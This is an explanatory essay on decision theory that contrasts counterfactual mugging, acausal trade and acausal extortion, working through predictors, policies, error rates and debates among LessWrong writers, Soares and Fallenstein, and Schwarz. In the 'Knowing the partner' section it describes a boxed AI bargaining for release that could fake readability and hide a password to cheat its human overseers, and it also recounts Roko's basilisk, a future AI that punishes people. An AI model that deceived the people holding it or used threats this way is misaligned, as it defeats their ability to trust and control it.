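# Telling acausal extortion apart from acausal trade and counterfactual mugging

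## What do counterfactual mugging, acausal trade and acausal extortion have in common?

Counterfactual mugging, acausal trade and acausal extortion are thought experiments in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose among its options. In each, another party can predict an agent's behaviour, and the agent must decide whether to give something up at a point when doing so leaves it worse off. Many people who write about these cases want an agent to pay in the mugging, keep its side of the trade and refuse the extortion, but it is hard to say what separates the extortion from the other two. Most of the discussion has taken place since 2009 in posts and comments on LessWrong, a community blog, and some has appeared in technical reports and the work of academic philosophers.

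### Predictors, branches and policies

A predictor is a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent would do, whether or not the two ever meet. It can be an ordinary person. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes someone interviewing for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character and wants a guard who would not steal even when sure of getting away with it. An applicant who plans to think about theft only once the night shift begins has probably already lost the job, because the interviewer's decision depends on a prediction of what the applicant would do on the shift.

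"Embedded Agency" gives a small card game that shows why this matters for choice. Alice draws a card that is High or Low with equal chance, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is High, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob's own payoffs make it best for him to state his honest belief. If Alice draws Low and shows the card, Bob says zero and she loses nothing. If she hides it and Bob has nothing else to go on, he says one half and she loses 25 cents, so showing the card looks clearly better.

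But Bob knows how Alice thinks. If she always shows Low cards, he can infer that a hidden card is High, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a High card. Each way the deal could go is a *branch*, and a rule fixing what Alice does in every branch is a *policy*. Alice loses 50 cents on average if she shows Low cards, but only 25 cents each time if she never shows her card. Never showing is therefore the better policy, even though it loses her 25 cents in the Low branch, where she could have lost nothing by showing her card. Demski and Garrabrant regard this game as equivalent to counterfactual mugging.

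### The three cases

The first case comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, an honest being that can predict the agent's decisions, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 on tails. The coin has landed tails. Omega explains all this, asks for the money, and will never return. The agent had not heard of the game before the toss, so it could not promise anything in advance. Tails is the *losing branch*, the one in which the agent is asked to pay and gets nothing back.

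One of the first comments under Nesov's post gave an everyday version. A lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them is worth $10,000. You are away, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you. It loses, and he would like his $100 back. Most people feel they owe it to him. Other commenters pointed out that the friendship is also worth something, and that Bob might have handed over the winnings even to a neighbour who would not have repaid him. Nesov's version avoids both complications because there is no friendship to protect and the $10,000 depends strictly on your willingness to pay.

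The second case is acausal trade, which LessWrong's *Acausal trade* defines as two agents each benefiting by predicting what the other wants and doing it, though they may have no way to communicate or affect each other. In its toy example, one agent mostly values time and the other mostly values space. Either may find itself in surroundings rich in the resource that only the other wants, and can then do the other a large favour while giving up little. Suppose two distant parties can each turn one unit of their own value into three units of the other's. If both give up a unit, each ends two ahead. If neither does, both stay at zero. If only one gives, the giver ends one behind and the other three ahead. Reputation, retaliation and courts cannot enforce the trade, since nothing either party does will ever reach the other. The trade depends only on the parties' predictions of each other, which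 have to be good enough for the bargain to be real.

In acausal extortion, a threatener can do $1,000 of harm to a target. It forecasts whether the target would pay $100 to avoid that harm. If it forecasts payment, it makes the demand, and it harms the target if the target then refuses. If it forecasts refusal, it leaves the target alone. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2015) describes a problem with the same pattern, called Counterfactual Blackmail. A researcher who has read an artificial agent's source code can release a virus that will cost both the researcher and the agent at least $150 million, unless the agent wires the researcher over $100 million within a day. The researcher is risk averse and releases the virus only if quite sure that the agent will pay.

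The threatener does not have to send a virus or a ransom letter, however. LessWrong's *Roko's basilisk* gives the example of Alice, who knows exactly how a later agent, Bob, will work. Bob will do things Alice likes if she left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she did not. Alice can work out this demand from Bob's design, even though he does not exist yet and has sent no message. The example reconstructs an argument that a user named Roko posted in 2010, about a future AI that would punish people who had imagined it and failed to help bring it about. Commenters mostly rejected the argument, objecting that such an AI, once it existed, would gain nothing by punishing anyone. The same general kind of demand can arise without that scenario, even between parties as far apart as the two traders. The "payment" is then something the target does in its own location that the threatener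 values, and the harm falls on something the target cares about in the threatener's location.

Forum writers usually call all of this "blackmail". According to a comment under *Duller blackmail definitions*, blackmail in law is a threat to reveal information, and extortion is the more general term. Commenters on LessWrong have complained about the loose usage and been told that it was too well established to change. Before the forums existed, Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a reprint of a 1959 lecture, applied the word to influencing anyone's choices by threats, including in diplomacy. "Extortion" is clearer for the general case, and "blackmail" means the same thing where it appears in a quoted title or problem.

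Set side by side, the payoffs look like this:

| Case and position | If the agent pays | If it refuses | What depends on the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mugging, after tails | Loses $100 | Loses nothing | $10,000 on heads, for payers only |
| Trade, at the agent's own end | Gives up 1 unit | Gives up nothing | 3 units from the other party, for givers only |
| Extortion, after the demand | Loses $100 | Loses $1,000 | The demand itself, which only expected payers face |

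In every row, paying leaves the agent worse off than it was before anyone asked. The extortion row differs in that refusing at that point is even worse. But there too, the $100 only prevents a harm that nobody would have threatened if they had expected the agent to refuse.

### What a causal agent does

Under causal decision theory, which Soares and Fallenstein describe as the academic standard, an agent should rank its acts by what they cause. An agent following this theory refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin has already landed and handing over $100 would cause only the loss of $100.

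Causal decision theory recommends keeping the unit in the trade as well. If the agent assigns probability *p* to the distant party giving, then giving is worth 3*p* − 1 and keeping is worth 3*p*, so keeping is better by one unit whatever *p* is. This result depends on holding *p* fixed while the agent's own choice varies. Soares and Fallenstein make the same point with the prisoner's dilemma, a game with the same ordering of payoffs, played between two identical deterministic programs. The causal calculation compares outcomes in which the copies match with one in which one cooperates and the other defects, although identical programs with identical inputs must make the same choice. Both copies therefore defect, and each gets less than if both had cooperated.

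In the extortion case, whether a causal agent pays depends on what would trigger the harm. If the virus is already running and only a payment will stop it, the agent pays, because losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher can see this in the agent's source code and therefore releases the virus. For those who accept the usual answers, a causal agent in that position gets all three cases wrong.

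But if the harm depends only on a distant threatener's forecast, giving in has no causal effect on it, and the causal agent refuses. This agent ignores forecasts of its behaviour when deciding what to do, which keeps it safe from such threats but also prevents it from trading acausally. An agent that takes these forecasts into account so that it can trade with distant partners is also one that distant threateners might hope to influence. The extortion problem is therefore most serious for the theories that were meant to improve on causal decision theory.

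Causal agents would often prefer to be built differently. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* observes that a causal agent refuses to pay Omega when faced with the mugging but would see the point of agreeing if asked early enough. If Omega predicts by scanning the agent, "early enough" means before the scan, when a commitment to pay will still shape the scanned copy. The agent declines if asked after the scan, even if it hasn't yet learned how the coin fell.

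So a causal agent cannot count on fixing itself by making commitments in time. In Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail variant, the researcher already has the agent's original source code, but has not yet decided whether to release the virus, when the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. The agent would do well to rewrite itself to refuse blackmail, because a researcher reading the old code would foresee the rewrite and leave it alone. But a causal agent assumes its present choice cannot affect the researcher's model of it, so it sees only the disadvantage of being unable to give in later. Depending on how one draws the causal graph, it might pay as much as $49 million to avoid the rewrite.

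### What an updateless agent does

An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned which branch it is in. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The first example was counterfactual mugging, written as a short computer program with heads and tails swapped. The agent's decision procedure appears in the line where Omega asks for the money and again inside Omega's prediction, on the line that decides whether to pay out the $10,000. To the extent that Omega predicts well, an agent choosing its answer to "the coin fell against you, will you pay?" is choosing what both lines will do. An updateless agent still takes the winning branch into account after learning that the coin went the other way.

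Soares and Fallenstein distinguish two ideas that apply to these cases. The first is to choose a policy, meaning a complete mapping from what the agent might observe to what it would do, and then take the action the policy gives for what the agent has observed. The second is to treat everything that depends on the agent's decision procedure, including a predictor's model of it, as varying with the choice. The first idea is enough to make even a causal agent refuse in ordinary Counterfactual Blackmail. It fails in Retro Blackmail, where the model comes from code that was copied earlier, so the agent also needs the second idea, which is also what lets two separated agents cooperate. Demski and Garrabrant add that choosing a policy this way makes sense only if the agent's earlier self could foresee every situation that might come up, which no realistic agent can do.

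In the running cases, an updateless agent would like its entries to be "pay", "give" and "refuse". By Nesov's calculation, paying Omega is worth $4,950 on average when judged from before the coin toss. Giving makes sense in the trade if the other party's gift really depends on it. Refusing the threatener makes sense if refusers seldom receive demands. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes an agent in a similar position whose refusal makes her ruin nearly certain if the threat comes, but brings the chance of its coming close to zero. If the demand comes anyway, the updateless agent still refuses. Soares and Fallenstein's explanation is that the agent acts as if it could not tell whether it was seeing a real demand or was part of the threatener's forecast.

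LessWrong's entry on counterfactual mugging calls it a "mixed-upside" case, meaning that the benefit of being updateless goes to other possible selves and not to the self who pays. The same is true of an extortion target that refuses and suffers the harm.

### The design problem

The task is to find a rule by which an agent pays in the mugging, honours the trade and refuses the extortion, without just listing the three cases and their answers. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, claimed in a 2010 reply to Roko that there is an obvious equilibrium in which an agent makes all positive acausal trades and ignores all acausal blackmail, but he acknowledged that no one had yet proved it formally.

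Not everyone agrees that one should pay the counterfactual mugger, cooperate in acausal trade and refuse acausal extortion. Nesov asked whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is really winning. Many decision theorists think it rational to defect even against a perfect copy of oneself. Wolfgang Schwarz, criticising functional decision theory, imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 once, and holds that of course one should pay. That is reasonable if the act is judged by itself. Someone who agrees with Schwarz, and who would also refuse the mugger and defect against the copy, as causal decision theory recommends, doesn't need a rule to tell the three cases apart, but will face predictors who know how they would act.

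For those who do want all three answers, simple rules fail. "Never pay when paying brings nothing back" gives the wrong answer in the mugging and the trade. "Do whatever a good predictor rewards" fails for extortion, because a threatener who has made a demand also treats payers better than refusers. Telling the agent to accept losses in its own branch for the sake of other branches doesn't help either, since both the mugging and extortion call for that, as a comment under Nesov (2010), *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"*, notes. The same willingness to take a loss recommends paying Omega, which costs $100 on tails and makes the heads branch worth more, and refusing a live demand, which costs an extra $900 and makes the branches without a demand more likely.

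Payoffs alone may not be enough to distinguish extortion from trade. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that extortion has the same payoff structure as bargaining over gains from trade, because once the threat exists, both sides do better if the target concedes something and the threatener doesn't carry out the threat. Nesov raised the same worry in the 2010 post. People tell the two apart by comparing them with a default in which the other party does nothing, but once an agent is weighing a demand, that default is no longer available. Without it, Nesov wrote, "abstaining from doing harm looks exactly like doing good", so not blowing up someone's car would look like a charitable gift.

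Nesov hypothesized that "blackmail" may be the feeling we get when our minds, through processes we do not understand, advise us not to cooperate, rather than a simple property of a decision problem. If so, "refuse blackmail" is not a usable rule until someone specifies how those processes sort cases. A threatener can exploit this. Another commenter imagined one who says that a third party is planning to hurt you, that stopping the attack is possible but expensive, and that you should cover the cost. A target who firmly refuses threats but cannot define a threat may well pay.

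## Does choosing the best overall policy already give the right answers?

An agent that compares whole policies may not need a definition of extortion. If the best policy includes both paying Omega and refusing the threatener, the agent can follow that policy. A short calculation shows that it does include both in the running cases. But to compare policies, the agent needs to know how the other party would behave if the agent's policy were different. The running cases specify this, but in real life it is often unknown.

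### The value of a policy

Call a policy π and a branch b. The value of the policy is the sum, over all branches, of the probability of each branch times the payoff in it:

V(π) = Σ P(b | π) × U(b, π)

Here P(b | π) is the probability of branch b if the agent follows policy π, and U(b, π) is the agent's payoff in that branch. The policy appears in both terms because it can change both how likely a branch is and what happens in it.

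In the mugging, heads and tails each have probability one half under any policy. An agent that pays has an expected gain of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000 = $4,950, and one that refuses gets nothing. In the extortion, suppose that the threatener forecasts perfectly. A policy of paying then guarantees a demand and is worth −$100, while a policy of refusing guarantees that no demand comes and is worth $0. The $1,000 of harm doesn't affect the calculation because it would happen only if the agent refused a demand, which has probability zero. In the trade, if the distant party gives exactly when it expects the agent to give, then giving is worth 3 − 1 = 2 units and keeping is worth 0. Choosing the policy with the highest expected value gives all three answers without a separate rule for threats.

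*Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability*, a follow-up post to *Counterfactual Mugging*, sets out the same expected-value calculation and discusses where its two probabilities of one half come from. They are the odds before the toss, whereas an agent that has seen tails gives heads a probability of zero, which makes the expected value of paying −$100. The coin need not be fair, since paying is the better policy whenever the chance of heads before the toss was above 1 in 101. But the agent has to take that chance from an earlier state of belief, and for this reason *Two Types of Updatelessness* calls the claimed gain "quite subjective".

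With a coin, it is obvious which earlier belief the agent should use. A discussion under that post considers an Omega that would have paid out if the second prime number were 4. Only an agent that had set aside basic arithmetic would think this had a fair chance of being true, so paying looks foolish. If the question is whether some very large number is prime, it is much less clear how many of its methods for testing primes the agent should set aside before choosing its policy. Refusing a perfect threatener doesn't raise this problem, because refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth less, whatever the odds that a threatener exists.

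### When the threatener makes mistakes

Real forecasts can be wrong, so suppose the threatener misjudges the target with probability *e*, whatever the target's policy. A payer mistaken for a refuser receives no demand, while a refuser mistaken for a payer receives the demand and then suffers the harm.

| Policy | Forecast right (probability 1 − *e*) | Forecast wrong (probability *e*) |
|---|---|---|
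| Pay | −$100 | $0 |
| Refuse | $0 | −$1,000 |

Paying costs $100(1 − *e*) on average and refusing costs $1,000*e*, so refusing is better when *e* is below 1/11, or about 9 percent. If the threatener is wrong 5 percent of the time, refusers lose $50 on average and payers lose $95. If it is wrong 20 percent of the time, refusers lose $200 and payers lose $80, so the best policy is to pay.

For a demand of D backed by a harm of H, refusing is better only when the forecast's error rate is below D/(D + H). This threshold is low when the demand is small relative to the harm. If the threatener asks for only $10 to avert the same $1,000 of harm, refusing is better only when the forecast is wrong less than once in 101 cases.

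### Mechanical, counterfactual and retro blackmail

*Functional Decision Theory* analyzes a case of this kind, the Mechanical Blackmail. A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and the agent. She has written a program that will publish it, costing each of them $1,000,000, unless the agent pays $1,000 within 24 hours. When the program starts, it notifies the agent, and from then on the blackmailer cannot stop it herself. She predicts the agent perfectly and runs the program only if she foresees payment. Should an agent who receives the notice pay?

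A causal agent pays, as it does when the virus is already running. So does an agent following evidential decision theory, which ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had done them. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she runs the program. Both agents would have bought a binding commitment to refuse if offered one early enough.

The paper's third agent, Fiona, follows functional decision theory, under which an agent asks what the world would be like if its decision procedure gave a different output. If her procedure's answer to the notice is "pay", she almost certainly receives the notice and loses $1,000. If the answer is "refuse", the notice almost certainly never comes, though she would almost certainly lose $1,000,000 if it did. She therefore refuses, even after receiving the notice. She uses the notice to identify which entry in her policy she is filling in, the one for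 having been blackmailed, but not to rule out the branch in which nobody blackmails her.

Fiona refuses only if the blackmailer is unlikely enough to wrongly expect a refuser to pay. At an error rate of 0.09 percent, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so she refuses. Above the break-even rate of 0.1 percent, she pays. (The paper gives 0.011 percent as an example of a rate at which she would pay, which must be a slip for 0.11 percent, since at 0.011 percent refusing would cost only $110 on average.) The threshold differs slightly from D/(D + H) because in this version the blackmailer never mistakes a payer for a refuser.

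Counterfactual Blackmail, the problem with the virus and the $100 million demand, has the same structure. Soares and Fallenstein consider it from the position of someone building the agent, who should build it to refuse. A causal agent that compares policies also chooses to refuse, because its policy is part of the source code that the researcher later reads.

Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher works from an old copy of the code, shows that "choose the best policy" can mean more than one thing. Let *q* be the probability that the researcher expects payment after reading that copy. A causal agent treats *q* as fixed. Paying then costs 100*q* million dollars and refusing costs 150*q* million, so paying is better for any *q* above zero. If *q* is 1, a rewrite that forced the agent to refuse would cost it an extra $50 million, which is why such an agent might pay $49 million to avoid one.

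Soares and Fallenstein hold that *q* should vary with the policy, because the agent in the old copy would reason as the present one does and reach the same conclusion. On this view, a policy of paying makes *q* equal to 1 and costs $100 million, while a policy of refusing makes it 0 and costs nothing. The two views share the same payoffs and formula, and differ only over whether P(b | π) should count everything that depends on the agent's reasoning or only what the agent's policy causes.

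Even if an agent that follows causal decision theory rewrites itself early, the new version does well only in problems of this kind that begin after the rewrite. Anyone with the original code can put the agent in a problem that began before the rewrite.

The approach that Soares and Fallenstein favour has a formal version, but with serious gaps. For Retro Blackmail, a program ranks the possible outcomes from best to worst as 0, −100 and −150 million dollars. Starting with the best, it looks for a mathematical proof that some policy leads to that outcome. It finds no proof that paying leads to 0, because the researcher blackmails payers, but it finds one for refusing, so it refuses. The method assumes that the program can always settle whether a proof exists, which no real computer can do. It can also go badly wrong when it evaluates an agent that provably always does the same thing. The statement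 "This agent does something else" is then false, and a false statement implies anything, so the program can prove that the option never taken leads to the best outcome on the list.

Schwarz makes a related complaint in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Fiona has to suppose that a mathematical function gives an output it does not give, and he knows of no good account of how to reason from an impossible supposition. Soares and Fallenstein agree that nobody has a satisfactory one. Even in simple stories, where it seems obvious what would follow if the agent's procedure gave a different answer, we rely on intuition rather than a worked-out theory.

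Refusal is also safe partly because of the details of these stories. In all three, the harm would fall on the threatener too, and the threatener makes the demand only when confident of payment. A threatener who ignored the target's policy would make the demand whether or not the target would pay, and the same calculation would then favour paying.

Soares and Fallenstein give one more problem, Evidential Blackmail, which involves a demand but no threat. An agent sees a 0.4 percent chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million. An honest researcher finds out whether the scandal is coming and predicts whether the agent would pay $100 million on receiving a certain letter. The researcher sends the letter in just two cases: there is no scandal and the agent would pay, or there is a scandal and the agent would not. The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

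An evidential agent who receives the letter pays, because paying would mean that there is no scandal. But paying does nothing to prevent one. An agent with a policy of paying loses $100 million in the 99.6 percent of cases without a scandal and $150 million in the rest, an average of $100.2 million. An agent with a policy of refusing loses $150 million when there is a scandal and nothing otherwise, an average of $0.6 million. The policy determines whether the letter is good or bad news, but doesn't change the chance of a scandal. Comparing the policies gives the right answer, and doesn't require deciding whether this is really blackmail.

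### Changing payoffs and changing probabilities

Both the mugging and blackmail call for the agent to accept a loss in its own branch, but Nesov suggested in 2010 that the loss improves a payoff in the mugging and a probability in blackmail. Paying Omega raises the payoff on heads from nothing to $10,000 and leaves the probability of heads at one half. Refusing blackmail makes the branch with no demand more probable without changing its payoff. Informally, you are being blackmailed when you wish this were not happening and the right response is whatever makes it least likely to happen.

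A comment under *Two Types of Updatelessness* makes a similar distinction. In counterfactual mugging, the agent who loses the coin toss exists whatever it does, but in some other problems, the situation would never have arisen if the agent had acted differently.

Nesov's contrast depends partly on how one draws the branches. The table above divides the extortion case into "forecast right" and "forecast wrong", which fixes the probabilities, so the policy changes only the payoffs, as in the mugging. The chance of receiving the demand is a safer basis for comparison because it does not depend on how the branches are labelled. Paying Omega leaves the chance of being asked at one half, while refusing the threatener cuts the chance of a demand from 1 − *e* to *e*.

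One commenter objected that the definition also fits the blackmailer. Suppose someone threatens to set off nuclear bombs, dooming both sides, unless the target gives in. A policy of carrying out the threat makes refusal less likely, so the threatener too accepts a loss in one branch to make that branch improbable. By the definition, a target who stands firm is then blackmailing the threatener. The commenter added that many ordinary negotiations also fit the pattern.

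Nesov replied that the objection leaves out some of the threatener's options. The threatener could have chosen not to make a threat, whether or not the target would have given in. That choice affects what happens in the branches outside the standoff, whereas the target can affect only how probable those branches are. Nesov guessed that this is why people do not think of a failed blackmailer as a victim. The commenter was not satisfied and asked for a small model of a case that was certainly blackmail. Nesov answered that ordinary blackmail would be a sufficient example.

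The reply works as long as the decision to threaten is still part of the threatener's policy. If the threatener has already irrevocably committed itself, both parties face the same kind of choice, and the asymmetry is much harder to see. The contrast describes a feature of the answer that the policy comparison gives, but it doesn't help an agent decide what to do, because the agent has to know that refusing is the right response before it can apply the label.

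### Paying one dollar to escape ruin

Schwarz thinks that refusing is the wrong answer. In his example, you can pay a blackmailer $1 to escape ruin. The blackmailer is extremely reliable at predicting people but not infallible, so a person who refuses blackmail can still be blackmailed. You are also certain that you will never face anything like it again, so refusing will not deter future blackmail. People who refuse may seldom be blackmailed, but you are already being blackmailed, and he points out that you can no longer choose to avoid that.

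The low price makes the example less damaging than it first appears. Suppose that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000. By the threshold above, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. Against a blackmailer who is right 99.9 percent of the time, refusing costs $1,000 on average and paying costs about $1, so an agent that compares policies would pay the dollar, as Schwarz would. But if the blackmailer is reliable enough to meet the one-in-a-million threshold, the agent will give up a million dollars to save one, even though it knows the prediction was wrong. Fiona does much the same when she refuses to pay $1,000.

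Schwarz admits that this is "not much of an objection", because neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. Part of the disagreement is about how to measure success. People who pay do better among those who have received a demand, but if the blackmailer is reliable enough, people who would refuse do better among everyone who might have received one. Schwarz accepts that an engineer who wanted an agent to do well over its lifetime would take into account the demands it avoids receiving. But he thinks a decision theory is better tested by how it does across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them.

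Some defenders of refusal reply that you may exist only in the blackmailer's simulation of you, where refusing does you no harm. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is the real version of himself. The defenders' reply also applies only to predictors who simulate people, and not to a blackmailer who judges people by how nervous they look.

Schwarz gets the benefits of refusing in another way, by giving a causal agent different preferences. A target who is proud enough would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than submit. Such a target refuses after the demand arrives because it then most wants to refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this will leave it alone. In the running extortion case, the target would have to value defiance at more than $900. This handles blackmail well, but the agent would need a separate wish to honour lost bets in order to pay Omega.

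### Commitments made in advance

The usual defence of refusing extortion is that the target would have committed to refusing beforehand if it could. *Functional Decision Theory* presents it as an advantage that agents like Fiona, who follow the theory, don't need to commit in advance, because they already act as they would have committed to act.

In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz accepts that commitments can be valuable but denies that this settles how an uncommitted person should choose. For him, binding yourself means turning your future self into an automaton that carries out a plan without making any decision. So it may be rational to bind yourself to refuse blackmail, but this does not show that someone who never did so should refuse.

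He also doubts that such commitments are beneficial in general. In Newcomb's Problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and nothing if it expects you also to take a second box containing $1,000. A commitment to taking one box seems good there, but it leaves you worse off in a variant Schwarz calls Newcomb's Revenge, where a demon fills the closed box only for people who would take both boxes in the original problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the variant, so those committed to taking one in the original leave with $1,000, while the others leave with $1,001,000. A similar demon could reward anyone it expected to give in to blackmail.

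*Functional Decision Theory* would exclude this demon as unfair, because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the demon is no more unfair than the original predictor. A commenter on his post answers that people constantly judge each other's trustworthiness and reward it, while demons who punish it are rare. That seems right about ordinary life, and the policy formula needs facts of this kind, because the value of a commitment depends on how often the agent will meet each kind of predictor, whether or not anyone considers them fair.

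A recent post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”*, tries to avoid the dispute over what is rational. It leaves that question to decision theory and proposes a separate "commitment theory" to study how an agent should bind its future self, even if the result looks irrational when the time comes. The agent makes one general commitment, "the great commitment", to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. Suppose Omega then threatens to reveal an embarrassing secret unless the agent pays $100, and would not have bothered to make the threat without expecting payment. The agent refuses out of something like loyalty to its past self.

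The post claims that this leads to the same actions as functional decision theory, including those people find hardest to accept. Its main example adapts a problem by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. Taking the right-hand box means hours of cleaning up glitter. The left-hand box is empty if Omega predicted that you would take it even on seeing a bomb inside, and otherwise contains a bomb. Omega is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. You see the bomb. Before the prediction, you would have accepted that tiny risk of burning to death to avoid the cleaning. Having made the great commitment, you take the left-hand box and die. Anyone who found Fiona's refusal absurd will probably find this worse, although it may be easier to imagine a person dying for a promise than for an expected-value calculation.

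Wei Dai objected that before the post tells people to force their future selves to be irrational, it should rule out a better account of rationality under which an agent always does what is rational. The post's author replied that the reframing was mainly a way to start a conversation with sceptics and did not work as a final theory.

An agent that makes the great commitment still has to work out which particular commitments are good by comparing policies. One reader asked whether they had just committed themselves to demanding $9 whenever they had to divide $10 with someone.

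### Taking the other party's response as given

Soares and Fallenstein discuss a game much like that one, which Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives that many dollars, and otherwise both get nothing. The program can simulate the human completely and chooses the policy it can prove is best. The human does not know how the program works but has heard it is a powerful predictor. The human therefore writes 9, expecting the program to foresee this and write 1. The program does write 1, because any higher number would get it nothing.

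The program's calculation is correct. The human wrote 9 because of a general belief that such programs give in, and no policy available to this particular program would have changed that. The most it can get is $1, even though it predicts much better than the human does.

A threatener could exploit its target's reasoning in a similar way by choosing the right price. Suppose a threatener misjudges 1 percent of its targets and can do $1,000 of harm. If it asks for $10, a policy of paying costs $9.90 on average and a policy of refusing costs $10, so a target that compares policies pays. A less accurate threatener can charge more. If it were wrong 9 percent of the time, it could ask for $98 and still be paid.

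This works only if the target treats the price and the error rate as fixed. If the threatener chose them after working out what the target would agree to, then a target known to refuse at any price might never have received the demand, and refusing could be the better policy. The formula can account for this, because P(b | π) can include the effect of the target's policy on the terms a threatener offers. But the target has to learn the size of that effect from some other source, and a threatener who wants to be paid has an incentive to make it look like zero.

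## When is an acausal bargain real enough to honour?

A trading partner has the opposite incentive to a threatener who makes a demand. It wants its contribution to seem to depend on the agent's, whether or not it does. Before giving anything up, the agent therefore needs reason to think that the other party's contribution varies with what the agent would do. It also needs to know the other party well enough to rule out that it would accept the agent's contribution and give nothing in return.

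### Dependence

In one parable, Omega's little sister Omicron puts $1,000,000 in box A and $1,000 in box B. She tells an agent that it may take either or both, and that she has already decided whether to fill box A. The agent takes both, which surprises an onlooker because the same agent would take only the closed box in Newcomb's Problem. The closed box's contents in that problem depend on a prediction of the agent's choice, but Omicron fills box A whatever she expects the agent to do, so leaving box B would cost the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing.

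The less the agent stands to lose relative to what it could gain, the less the other party's action has to depend on what the agent would do. Suppose the distant party in the running trade gives with probability *a* if the agent would give, and with probability *b* if it would not. Giving is worth 3*a* − 1 and keeping is worth 3*b*, so giving is better only if *a* − *b* is more than one third. If the distant party predicts givers and keepers equally well, it must be right more than two-thirds of the time. In Newcomb's Problem, the gap only has to exceed one thousandth, so a predictor that is right more than 50.05 percent of the time is accurate enough. In counterfactual mugging, the gap has to exceed one hundredth.

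A high *a* does not by itself make a bargain worth honouring. In a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, *a* and *b* are both 1, and the agent should keep its unit. The answer can change if other parties care how the agent treats rocks. Suppose one opponent in ten is a rock, and the rest give only to agents that would give to everyone, rocks included. An agent that gives to everyone gains a net two units per opponent. An agent that exploits rocks gets three units from each rock and nothing from anyone else, an average of 0.3 per opponent.

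Dependence rules out sham trades but not extortion. Once a threatener has made its demand, its next action depends on the target's compliance at least as closely as a trading partner's gift depends on the agent's gift.

### Knowing the partner

Suppose some people have a powerful AI locked in a box and will release it in exchange for half the universe. They inspect its code, understand most of it, and put the chance that it will keep the bargain at 50 percent. That gives them a quarter of the universe on average, which sounds better than their other prospects, so they let it out. Even if their estimate is correct for AIs in general, this AI has no reason to keep the bargain, because they would also have released a treacherous AI that looked the same to them.

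The AI has an incentive to be readable, but a stronger incentive to fake readability. It could hide a password in a part of its mind that the humans cannot follow, and honour bargains only with partners who can find it. It could then cheat the humans without losing anything in its dealings with those partners.

Games between computer programs illustrate what sufficient knowledge would look like. In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, each program reads the other's source code before choosing. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes CliqueBot, which cooperates only with exact copies of itself, and FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which says that if a system can prove that a statement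 would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement. A proof that both FairBots cooperate would make both cooperate, so such a proof exists, and they find it. According to *Math for AI safety*, Duclaux and colleagues have formalized this kind of argument in Lean 4, a language for computer-checked proofs.

Nobody can exploit FairBot by accepting its cooperation while defecting. However, it would cooperate with the rock, because it can easily prove that the rock cooperates and ignores whether the rock's cooperation depends on its own. Another program, PrudentBot, also checks that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects, so it does not cooperate with the rock.

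Reading code is much harder in practice than in the theorems. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. Analysing that code proved so fragile that the top finishers ignored it. Distant agents may have no code to read. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) lists as an open problem how to assess dependence in that situation, especially between humans. Its model assumes that the parties have common knowledge and the same prior beliefs, which the paper calls unrealistic.

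This difficulty is reassuring for a potential victim of extortion. In a 2014 Reddit comment that LessWrong reproduces, Yudkowsky pointed out that a threatener would much rather have the target believe the threat than spend resources carrying it out. The threatener is like a player in the prisoner's dilemma who wants the other side to expect cooperation, and then defects. The target would need to know the threatener very well to be confident that the threat was real. Yudkowsky thought that nobody on Earth knew enough to get themselves blackmailed, even if they tried.

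Two traders have a reason to acquire this knowledge, because each gains from a bargain that both can trust. A target of extortion does not, since being able to verify a threat gives the threatener a motive to carry it out. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would put in the effort. This difference between trade and extortion protects the target only while staying ignorant is the easy option. An agent that can model distant trading partners may also be able to model distant threateners, and may learn of a threat before deciding that it would rather not know. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, a post for people frightened by Roko's argument, accepts that extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but worries about what happens after advanced AI exists, when the argument that it fails would no longer apply.

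### Partners who may not exist

Distant traders may not know whether their partners exist. In *"Fully" acausal trade*, Armstrong (2019) compares a prisoner's dilemma against a copy in the next room, whom you will interact with afterwards, with one against a copy in another universe, whom you will not. He calls only the second "fully" acausal. His earlier LessWrong posts model this kind of trade with agents in separate rooms who never interact and are unsure who else is there.

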